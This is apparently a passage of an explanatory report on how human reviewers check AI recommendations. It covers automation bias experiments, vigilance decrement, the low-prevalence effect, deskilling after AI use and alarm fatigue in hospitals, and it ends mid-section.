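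A newer experiment gives a more favourable picture of expertise. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 residents, doctors training in radiology. The residents read 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and decided what to do next, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan. About half of the estimates were wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

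Junior residents chose the right next step in 77% of cases when the AI's estimates were good and 45% when they were bad. In the cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Senior residents, who had completed their breast imaging rotation, barely changed, at 91% and 89%. The junior residents did suspect a problem, since their median confidence in the AI fell from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale when it was wrong. The senior residents' confidence fell from 5 to 1.

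The two experiments gave different results on how far expertise protects reviewers, and the task may explain why. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues gave the residents written findings instead of images. A senior resident who reads a description of a typical malignant lump next to a low risk estimate can see the contradiction at once. Dratsch's readers had to find and interpret the signs in the image themselves, which left more room for a suggestion to influence what they saw. With ten residents in each group, the later experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect on senior staff.

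In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether wrong recommendations from a language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) would mislead doctors trained in AI. The doctors could choose whether to consult the model, which gave some erroneous recommendations to one group and only error-free ones to the other. The erroneous advice misled doctors despite their training, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning.

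That result matters for hospitals that plan to rely on a training course and optional use. The course may still have helped, because an untrained group might have done even worse. The control group had good AI advice rather than none, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors with a faulty model did worse than they would have without AI.

### Which errors get through

Reviewers catch some kinds of error much more often than others, even within a single task. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables. A statement above each table gave a figure "according to the AI", such as a company's direct emissions in 2020, and the person marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

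Beck and colleagues scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. People caught 82% of spelling-type errors, such as mixed-up digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

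A person can find a mixed-up digit by comparing two numbers, but the rule errors pass a plausibility check because they involve a number that is in the table. Similarly, a physician might notice a dose with an extra zero but miss that a drug prescribed at an ordinary dose doesn't suit the patient.

The study had no group without AI figures, so the 31% can't all be attributed to automation bias. Many of these people might have made the same mistakes if they had extracted the figures themselves. In one table, the AI's figure was correct, but only someone who knew an accounting distinction could tell, and 21% of people accepted it. The errors on that table seem to reflect the difficulty of the question more than undue trust in the AI.

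The researchers also varied how much work it took to reject a figure. Half of the participants only had to mark it as incorrect, and the other half also had to type the right one. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures and let more wrong ones through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised the criterion for rejecting a figure without making people worse at telling right from wrong. A hospital that requires a written reason for every rejection but not for approvals would be adding the same sort of extra work.

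Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference to their performance. The bonus was small, and most people had little chance of winning it. Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants may already have been trying their best, in which case even a larger bonus would not have helped them learn the rules.

A person's attitude to AI was the best predictor of performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity. Some participants had filled in a survey about AI and automation a week before the task. Those who liked AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall than those with a low opinion of it. This is a correlation, and more than half of the participants had not taken the survey.

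Sceptics also wrongly rejected more correct figures, but the mix of cases limited the effect on their accuracy. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would score 57%. If a sceptic caught 10 percentage points more of the errors than an enthusiast and rejected 5 points more of the correct outputs, 700 figures in Beck's mix would produce 40 extra catches and 15 extra false rejections. In the hospital, where 60 of 1,200 recommendations were wrong, the same differences would produce 6 extra catches and 57 extra false rejections. A manager who hired sceptics because of this experiment might therefore not get the improvement they expected.

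### Feeling sure and being right

The evidence suggests that reviewers mostly don't know when a check has been too shallow and needs repeating. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to do with a *coding agent*, an AI system that writes and edits programs by itself. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a hidden fault that the tests missed in the other two. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

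Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of the 71 usable tasks that had one, or 39%. After each task, they rated their confidence that their code met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 failures, they gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the fault than when they had missed it (4.3 against 4.1 in the first three tasks, and 4.2 against 3.9 in the last three).

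These people relied on the supplied tests alone in only six of the 71 tasks, but they often chose the wrong things to check. In 23 tasks they did something generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 40, they examined a risk connected with the requirements, and 35 of those checks produced evidence that could have exposed the fault. They didn't see what the evidence meant in five of those 35 tasks. In the other 30 they recognised the fault, and they fixed it in 26. Two more fixes came about in other ways.

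In one task, a program had to calculate a member's balance from charges that were approved, refunded or cancelled. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal the error, and a test with a cancelled charge wouldn't either. A test with one approved charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To choose that test, a person first has to think about how the code might be wrong.

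Time spent was a better sign of success than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though part of the difference must be time spent on repairs. Those who succeeded also spent a larger share of the task not typing (62%, against 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. But in Beck and colleagues' experiment, people spent about 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it rightly or wrongly, so extra time isn't always a reliable sign of good review.

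People's ratings of their own thoroughness were slightly more informative than their confidence. Of the 16 participants who caught one hidden fault and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the one they caught. But the ratings were not useful for comparing people, so a manager couldn't use them to identify careless reviewers.

More skilled programmers did better here too. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The fault mattered even more than the programmer, with success ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall average of 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted.

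Programmers writing the code without an agent would also have made mistakes. The experiment had no such group, so it can't show whether they would have made more or fewer.

### Does trust build up after correct answers?

Before the main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they checked the system's work at first, decided it was doing well, and then stopped checking. Others said they didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

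The programming results may show the same pattern. A single correct task seems to have been enough to cancel the effect of an earlier failure. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the tests had failed, and in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

The 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The warning had no apparent effect when the cases weren't split by position, since participants found about 40% of hidden faults whether or not they had already met a visible one. Success also rose from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. In the second half, more of their checks exposed the fault and they more often understood what they saw, but they didn't check more often. Because everyone got the results, some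 of the improvement could have come from practice rather than from seeing the results.

Beck and colleagues ran a much larger test of early impressions. The AI's first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This had no meaningful effect on how people handled the next seven. Participants may have arrived with firm opinions about AI that three examples couldn't shift, or they may have judged each table separately. Either way, a few correct answers don't reliably make people careless. Trust could still grow slowly over months of use, which an experiment lasting an hour or so can't detect.

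### When accepting is the sensible choice

Following a system that is usually right is often reasonable. Suppose 1,000 patients each have two possible treatments. The system picks the right one 95% of the time, the physician working alone picks it 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 230 patients, and the system will be right in 190 of those cases and the physician in 40.

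A physician who always defers to the system will catch none of its 50 errors, leaving 50 patients with the wrong treatment. Overriding the system at every disagreement will correct 40 of those errors but make 190 correct decisions wrong, leaving 200 patients with the wrong treatment. If those are the only two choices, deferring is better, so a sensible policy can produce a catch rate of zero. To improve on that, the physician needs a way to tell which 40 of the 230 disagreements are system errors.

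A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove automation bias. The case for bias is strongest where reviewers had easy access to decisive evidence. In the flight simulator, a glance at a gauge would have shown whether the recommendation was right, although even a glance took some attention from the joystick. The prescribing students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment had a drug reference built into the screen.

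The case is weaker for Dratsch's radiologists. They had seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Laplace's rule, a standard estimate for someone who knows nothing else, adds one imagined success and one imagined failure to that record, which gives an 11 in 12 (92%) chance that the next suggestion will be correct. Relying on the system made sense at first and less sense as wrong suggestions accumulated, but the radiologists had no way to confirm which suggestions were wrong.

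### How the experiments differ from practice

Most of these experiments lack an unaided group, and all of them contain far more errors than a well-tested system should produce.

| Experiment | Wrong or missing AI output | Unaided comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 12 of 100 events | Yes |
| Lyell and colleagues | 3 of 9 patients | Yes |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms after the training set | No, compared with correct suggestions |
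| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | About half of the cases | No, compared with correct estimates |
| Beck and colleagues | 4 of the 7 scored tables | No |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 4 of 6 tasks, with the fault hidden in 2 | No |

The trial by Qazi and colleagues is another that had no unaided group. Sánchez rates the evidence that relying on AI harms clinicians' performance as a "signal", a label for findings from single studies or from designs that leave other explanations open. If that rating is right, the studies can't establish how large the harm is or how long it lasts. The two experiments in the table with an unaided comparison do show that faulty aids caused errors people would otherwise have avoided, but their participants were students using simulators.

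Reviewers might catch fewer errors in ordinary work than in the laboratory, where frequent mistakes give them good reason to become suspicious. Or they might catch more, because researchers often plant convincing errors, while some of the errors real systems make are absurd and easy to spot. The stakes also differ. One of the programmers said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have put more effort into serious work, and physicians might say the same about treating a real patient.

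The hospital's physician meets only about three errors in a day of 60 recommendations.

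## What happens to attention and skill when errors are rare?

Three errors among 60 recommendations would be a high rate in many monitoring jobs. Psychologists began to study monitoring during the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay kept missing German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that these operators missed more signals the longer they watched, despite extensive training and obvious motivation. In 1943, Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why.

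### Mackworth's clock

In a study published in 1948, Mackworth had participants watch a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one step a second, and report whenever it skipped a step. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, puts the rate at 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about 1% of the steps.

People get worse at detecting rare signals as a monitoring task goes on. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*, and most of it usually occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes. In one experiment, detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more slowly after that. Participants who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered fully.

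Accounts differ on whether encouragement helped. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that a phone call, a rest or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Shalev, however, describes the phone call as a message, one hour in, that encouraged people to try harder, and says their performance then rose sharply. Shalev says the measure that failed was a briefing, which told participants to be on high alert and expect more signals while an aircraft shown on a second display was in a "danger zone".

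The call may have worked by interrupting the monotony or by motivating people, and we can't tell which from one call. The briefing resembles what a hospital is most likely to do, which is to tell physicians in advance to watch for errors.

A newer study, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026), tested the effect of feedback on 595 students. They had to pick out zeros from a stream of Ds and backward Ds, each on screen for 40 milliseconds. The nine-minute task had five blocks with ten-second pauses between them, and half of the students saw an accuracy score during each pause. Sensitivity (*d′*) fell by 0.17 per block among students who saw no score and by 0.03 among those who did.

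According to one theory, monitoring uses up a mental resource that only rest can restore. Seeing a score doesn't provide rest, so Robison and colleagues' result fits better with theories in which people gradually turn their attention to other things. They also mention older studies in which false feedback helped, which suggests that feedback works partly by motivating people and not just by showing them their mistakes. The hospital's physician gets no score, accurate or false.

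### What a falling catch rate can mean

Suppose Dr Cole, the best of the three invented physicians, catches 80% of errors in the morning but only 60% late in the afternoon. Her sensitivity may have fallen, or her criterion may have become stricter. Klein and Feltmate stress another possibility, that people stop attending for a while because they look away, daydream or fall asleep.

The table shows what each explanation would do to her false override rate, using the formulas for *d′* and *c*.

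| Dr Cole's state | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 80% | 5% |
| Afternoon, sensitivity down from 2.5 to 1.3 | 60% | 15% |
| Afternoon, criterion up from 0.4 to 1.0 | 60% | 1% |
| Afternoon, approving a quarter of cases without looking | 60% | 4% |

A loss of sensitivity would be worst for the reviewer's patients, because she would both miss more wrong recommendations and override more correct ones. She would need rest or cases that are easier to judge. If her criterion has become stricter, she still notices suspicious signs but lets them pass. Convincing her that errors are more common or more harmful than she assumes could restore her catch rate, though she would also override more correct recommendations. If she has stopped looking, better evidence on the screen won't help until something brings her attention back.

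The catch rate is the same in all three afternoons, so only the false overrides can distinguish them. In most vigilance experiments, however, people make hardly any false reports. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain why the dispute has continued as a result. A stricter criterion should reduce both detections and false reports, but false reports that start near zero can barely fall. Only the drop in detections is then visible, and it looks exactly like a loss of sensitivity. If detections fall from 80% to 60% while false reports stay at 1%, the calculated *d′* falls from 3.2 to 2.6, whatever the cause.

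Lapses of attention also distort the calculation. If Dr Cole ignores a quarter of her cases, the formulas give a *d′* of 2.0 and a *c* of 0.8. These values suggest that she has become less able and more cautious, even though her ability and caution are unchanged in the cases she reads.

A hospital would struggle to work out which problem it had. If Dr Cole worked at her afternoon level all day, she would see 57 correct recommendations and wrongly override about one, two or eight of them, depending on the explanation. She would see only three errors, so the hospital would need weeks of records to establish that her catch rate had fallen at all. Someone would also have to find out independently which recommendations had been wrong.

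### How the evidence has shifted

Researchers disagreed as soon as they applied signal detection theory to vigilance. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people became more cautious about reporting signals as a watch went on, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that people's sensitivity to signals fell. In the late 1970s, Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results. In the studies he reviewed, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly, at least one every 2.5 seconds or so, and people had to compare each event with a standard held in memory.

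A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered a much wider range of tasks and found that sensitivity declined in the vast majority of its 138 experimental conditions. But many of those conditions may have had the problem of too few false reports.

Thomson and colleagues tested this with a task in which people watched a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words named creatures without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. When the researchers counted every word, this group's sensitivity appeared to fall over time. When they compared the targets only with the names of other creatures, people became more cautious but no less sensitive. Klein and Feltmate agree with other critics that the paper ignores much of the earlier literature.

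A more recent method separates lapses of attention from the other two explanations, lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Researchers vary how obvious the signals are and plot how often people detect them at each level. Someone who has lost sensitivity will miss more of the faint signals, but someone who has stopped attending will miss obvious ones as well. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that the first study to use this method found all three, but that later studies found robust evidence only for the stricter criterion and lapses. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite a 2026 experiment by McCarley and colleagues that found no change in sensitivity.

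On balance, recent evidence therefore suggests that people miss rare errors because they become reluctant to report them or stop paying attention, rather than because they lose the ability to detect them. Klein and Feltmate, however, think a loss of sensitivity shouldn't be ruled out for every kind of task. Lupiáñez and colleagues also describe studies in which people who were more motivated and interested declined less and had fewer lapses into mind wandering. If the same is true of sign-off, a physician who approves a bad recommendation late in the day could often have spotted the problem, but wasn't reading attentively or didn't think the doubt was worth raising.

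### From the clock to the desk

Participants in Mackworth's experiment could not go back to a signal they had missed, whereas a physician can reread the recommendation and reopen the laboratory record. This should make the decline smaller. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people miss long signals less often than brief ones, although the benefit levels off at about four seconds.

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 vigilance studies. He found that vigilance declined slightly when signals stayed still, and that this decline was essentially complete after about 35 minutes. The decline was larger for moving signals, which he attributed to extra eye fatigue. A page of text is closer to his still signals. However, he complained that almost all the studies left out important details of their conditions.

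At eight minutes per recommendation, the physician also works far more slowly than the pace at which Parasuraman expected sensitivity to fall. Some complex monitoring tasks have produced little or no decline over several hours, including ones in which people watched 6 to 36 sources at once. Their performance was still far from perfect, because they missed signals from the start. But another experiment, with three displays, found an unusually steep decline, so complexity alone doesn't prevent one.

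An experiment by Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, suggests how time pressure could matter. For 40 minutes, 57 students judged pairs of letters, with a new pair every two seconds. Some compared the letters with a rule held in memory, and others only compared the two letters with each other. Performance declined more steeply on the memory task than on the other task only when the researchers counted slow answers as misses. Eye tracking also showed growing delays, especially between looking at the second letter and responding.

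So a tired person may reach the right answer, but too late. A physician who can take ten minutes over a case instead of eight loses two minutes, but one with a queue of patients waiting for treatment could approve the recommendation before noticing what is wrong with it. Having time doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will use it, either. Some of the AI users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed worked at their own pace and still stopped checking without noticing that they had.

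### Missing what seldom appears

Even a well-rested physician may miss the first error of the day because errors are rare. This problem is separate from fatigue, so a break won't solve it.

Baddeley and Colquhoun separated sensitivity from criterion in a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe. People looked at rows of six discs, one row every two seconds, and reported any row in which one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. When these rows were more common, people found more of them and also made more false reports, as they would with a looser criterion. Over time, their criterion became somewhat stricter but their sensitivity didn't change.

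Rarity may explain part of the vigilance decrement. Experimenters usually let people practise with frequent signals, so participants may begin the real task expecting too many. As they learn how rare the signals are, they report fewer. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies that strongly supports this explanation.

In *visual search*, where people look for a target among other items, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with artificial baggage X-rays. Their volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that similar results appear in tasks as simple as finding a T among Ls.

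Some of these misses may have been slips of the finger. When almost every answer is "no target", people get into the habit of pressing that key, and may press it an instant before they notice the target. They would correct the answer if given the chance. A sign-off screen with one large approve button could produce the same kind of slip, and letting reviewers withdraw an approval within a few seconds would catch some of these errors.

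But people also search less when they expect to find nothing. Researchers call the point at which someone gives up and answers "absent" the *quitting threshold*. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* explains that rare targets seem to lower this threshold, so people inspect less of the image. It also cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists hadn't looked at the area around the cancer in more than a third of the cases they missed, and an undo button can't fix that kind of error.

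*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the best test on professionals, which took place in routine breast screening at an urban hospital. Only three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the hospital's normal work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the session, where half the cases had cancer.

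These were the same cancers, so harder images can't explain the difference. But the later session was also a test with no patient waiting for the result, which may have led the radiologists to concentrate harder. The experiment shows how much a test with many errors to find can overstate everyday performance, and rarity is probably a large part of the explanation.

Other studies have found much smaller effects. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024), people found 48.4% of moderately common targets and 43.5% of rare ones. That study also disputes the idea that people miss rare targets because they give up sooner, at least for moving displays. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Similarly, a physician might catch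 a tenfold overdose however rare such mistakes were, but miss subtler errors much more often when they were rare.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove where it occurs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven measures that Wolfe's team tried, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms. The benefit is one reason to consider placing seeded errors (known mistakes) in a review queue. A 2026 study, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, still describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

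These findings apply to sign-off better than the clock test does. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that experts who screen images, unlike people in vigilance experiments, can look at each image for as long as they choose. Evans's radiologists had that freedom in their normal work and still missed nearly a third of the cancers. Sign-off differs from screening in that the reviewer checks a recommendation against a record instead of searching an image. A reviewer who decides case by case what to open can give up early, much as someone searching an image can, though a fixed list of things to check would prevent the reviewer from doing so in quite the same way.

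### Why a better system's errors are harder to catch

If rare errors are harder to catch, improving the AI will reduce the share of its errors that the reviewer catches. This would happen even with a perfectly rational reviewer who never got bored.

If 5% of recommendations are wrong, and accepting a wrong one does 19 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the best criterion is zero. A physician with the same sensitivity as Dr Boyd (1.6) who used that criterion would catch 79% of the errors and override 21% of the correct recommendations.

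Now suppose the hospital buys a system that is wrong only 0.5% of the time. Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 199 to 1, so the physician should reject only on signs about 10.5 times (199 ÷ 19) as likely to accompany an error as a correct recommendation. In signal detection theory, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of that ratio divided by the sensitivity:

*c* = ln(10.5) ÷ 1.6 ≈ 1.5

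With this criterion, the physician catches only 25% of the errors. The physician is as skilled as before and still makes the best available choices, but most signs of trouble are now false alarms.

Patients are nevertheless better off. Among 10,000 recommendations, errors that get past the physician fall from 106 to 37, and needless overrides fall from about 2,000 to about 120. Most of the improvement comes from the system, though, and physicians now catch only a quarter of the errors that remain. A hospital that assumed its physicians still caught 79% would expect 11 errors to get through instead of 37.

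Real reviewers may do worse than this calculation suggests. At 60 recommendations a day, the physician would see three errors every ten working days instead of three a day, and would have few chances to learn what they look like. Fewer errors would also give the physician less reason to open the record. Developers tend to fix the obvious faults first, so the remaining ones may be more plausible, which would lower the physician's sensitivity. If sensitivity fell from 1.6 to 1.0, a physician using the best criterion would catch only about 3% of the errors.

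### Losing the ability to check

Attention can recover after a break, but a skill takes longer to restore once someone has stopped practising it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of automated industrial processes. Designers automate most of the work and leave people with the parts they couldn't automate. The operators no longer practise the task regularly, but have to monitor the equipment and take over when something unusual happens. Bainbridge concluded that they need more training than they did before automation.

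The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths. They compared only examinations done without the AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

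That is a fall of about a fifth within a few months. But the study was observational, and the two periods involved different patients. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skill but got used to waiting for the AI to mark a growth, and so searched less carefully when it was off. They might break that habit more quickly than they could relearn a skill.

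The study also measured how well doctors worked without AI, which is different from how well they catch its errors. But a doctor who searches the bowel less thoroughly is also less likely to notice a growth that the AI missed.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direct human involvement. A person who oversees an agent may have to follow its plan, the tools it uses and the content it produces, all of which appear faster than anyone can review them. This work requires critical thinking and knowledge of the task, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of such systems weakens both.

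They cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also warn that if overseers approve bad work, training may reinforce it, because developers commonly train AI systems on people's responses.

This position paper argues for a view instead of reporting a new experiment. Much of the research it draws on studied people who let an AI do a task for them, such as writing an essay, rather than people whose job was to check the AI's work. Using an AI and overseeing it overlap when a programmer does both, but a physician who checks a dose against a kidney result still practises part of the skill, unlike one who only approves doses. The claim that oversight itself weakens the overseer's skills therefore depends on whether the job includes real verification.

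Whether reviewers keep their skills also depends on what else they do. A doctor who sees patients every morning still practices diagnosing and prescribing without the system's help, while one who signs off on recommendations all day does not. The risk may be greatest for people who haven't learned the work yet. Mitchell and colleagues point out that newcomers who rely on AI may never develop the knowledge needed to step in. In the experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, the senior residents who resisted the AI's bad estimates had already completed a rotation in breast imaging. A hospital that replaces that kind of training with AI could end up with no one able to review the AI's work.

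## What do frequent alerts and approval requests do to reviewers?

If a hospital uses software to flag suspicious recommendations, most of the flags will be false when errors are rare, even if the software is accurate.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a warning tool flags 9 of them but also flags 99 of the 990 correct ones (10%). The physician sees 108 flags, and only 9 of them (8%) point to a real error. False flags outnumber true ones because far more recommendations are correct than wrong.

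Like the physician's own suspicions, the flags become less reliable as the AI system improves. If 5% of recommendations were wrong, as in the original hospital, 32% of the same tool's flags would be right, compared with about 4% if 0.5% of recommendations were wrong.

The flags are still useful. Nine of the 108 flagged recommendations are wrong, compared with one of the 892 unflagged ones, which is about 74 times the error rate. If a check takes two minutes and catches any error present, checking all the flagged recommendations takes 3.6 hours and finds all nine errors. Checking the rest takes almost 30 hours and finds one more, but skipping them would mean missing that error.

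The tool probably won't seem very useful to the physician. At 60 recommendations a day, it produces six or seven flags, but a true one only about every other day. At any point, there is a 35% chance that the next 12 flags will all be false.

For half of the flags to be right, the tool could flag no more than 9 of the 990 correct recommendations. Requiring stronger evidence for each flag would reduce false flags, but the tool would then miss more errors. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) describes a randomised trial of this tradeoff with bedside monitors. Lowering the alarm threshold for blood oxygen from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but patients had significantly more episodes of genuinely low oxygen.

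### How people treat an alert that is usually wrong

In laboratory experiments, people who hear many false alarms quickly learn to ignore them or respond more slowly, as Bonafide and colleagues (2015) note in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. One experiment they cite, by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), concerns *probability matching*, in which people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true.

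A physician who did this with the warning tool would check about 8% of the flags, or nine of the 108. If all flags looked alike, the physician would catch fewer than one error on average and miss more than eight that the tool had flagged.

Probability matching is hard to defend when flags look alike. Each check has a one in 12 chance of finding an error, so finding one takes 12 checks on average, or 24 minutes of the physician's time. Checking a flag is worthwhile if missing an error would be worse than losing that time. Since the same reasoning applies to all 108 flags, the physician should check either all of them or none.

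Checking only some flags makes sense when the physician can tell which are more likely to be right. A flag for a tenfold overdose is worth checking even if the last 20 flags for slightly unusual doses were false. So a low response rate could come from probability matching or from good judgement about which flags matter.

### Alarms in intensive care

*Alarm fatigue* is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many that needed no action. Hospital deaths made the term widely known. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes the death of a patient at a prestigious US medical centre in 2010. The patient's monitor had sounded several low heart rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, but no staff working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to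 the death.

Throughout March 2013, Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units, with 77 beds, at the University of California, San Francisco. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2.6 million alarms. Most only displayed a message, but 381,560 made a sound. These audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

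Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against other measurements and records, and judged 88.8% of them false. For example, they counted an alarm signalling that the heart had stopped as false if the patient's arterial blood pressure hadn't dropped. The 88.8% covers only six types of alarm, which made up about 3% of the audible ones, so we can't use it to estimate how many of the 2.6 million were false.

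Even a true alarm may not call for action. The nurse scientists confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, but in 93% of those cases the rhythm didn't last long enough to need treatment. Drew and colleagues didn't study the staff's responses, so their results show how many alarms nurses face but not how the alarms affect them.

### Do nurses slow down?

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 210 hours of 36 nurses caring for 40 children at a Philadelphia hospital. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a door or window. They compared this time with the number of *non-actionable* alarms (ones that needed no response) from the same child in the previous two hours.

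The table gives the response times in minutes. The modelled times come from a statistical curve that the researchers fitted to the data.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled | Intensive care, observed median | Ward, modelled | Ward, observed median | Ward, time by which nurses had answered 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
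| 30 to 79 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, responses slowed steadily as alarms accumulated. On the ward, heavy alarm exposure went with more very long delays but no general slowdown. After 80 or more alarms, the median response was slightly faster than after fewer than 30, but the slowest quarter of responses took almost an hour or longer.

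Alarm fatigue would explain these results, but so would a heavy workload, because a child who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may also need more care. The sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. Nurses also knew these children, and a nurse who has found a loose sensor on the same restless baby five times has good reason to expect another. The text messages that alerted nurses gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so they didn't help nurses choose which alarms to answer.

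Paine and colleagues reviewed the research up to April 2015 and found only two studies that compared nurses' alarm load with their response times. One was the Philadelphia study, and the other was a study by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues of adults on a hospital ward. In the second study, nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for those with the fewest. But response times were not associated with how many false alarms the nurses had faced, so workload seems a more likely explanation for the slower responses than a loss of trust in the alarms.

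A larger Philadelphia study, also led by Bonafide, followed 38 nurses and 100 children between 2014 and 2015. Becker's Hospital Review reported that only 50 of 11,745 alarms (about one in 235) were actionable, and that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. However, nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in about a minute, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*. They also responded faster if they had already answered an alarm that needed intervention, as expected if people judge alarms by their track record. They were also faster early in their shifts, which fits the usual decline over time on monitoring tasks.

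### A small effect in Sweden

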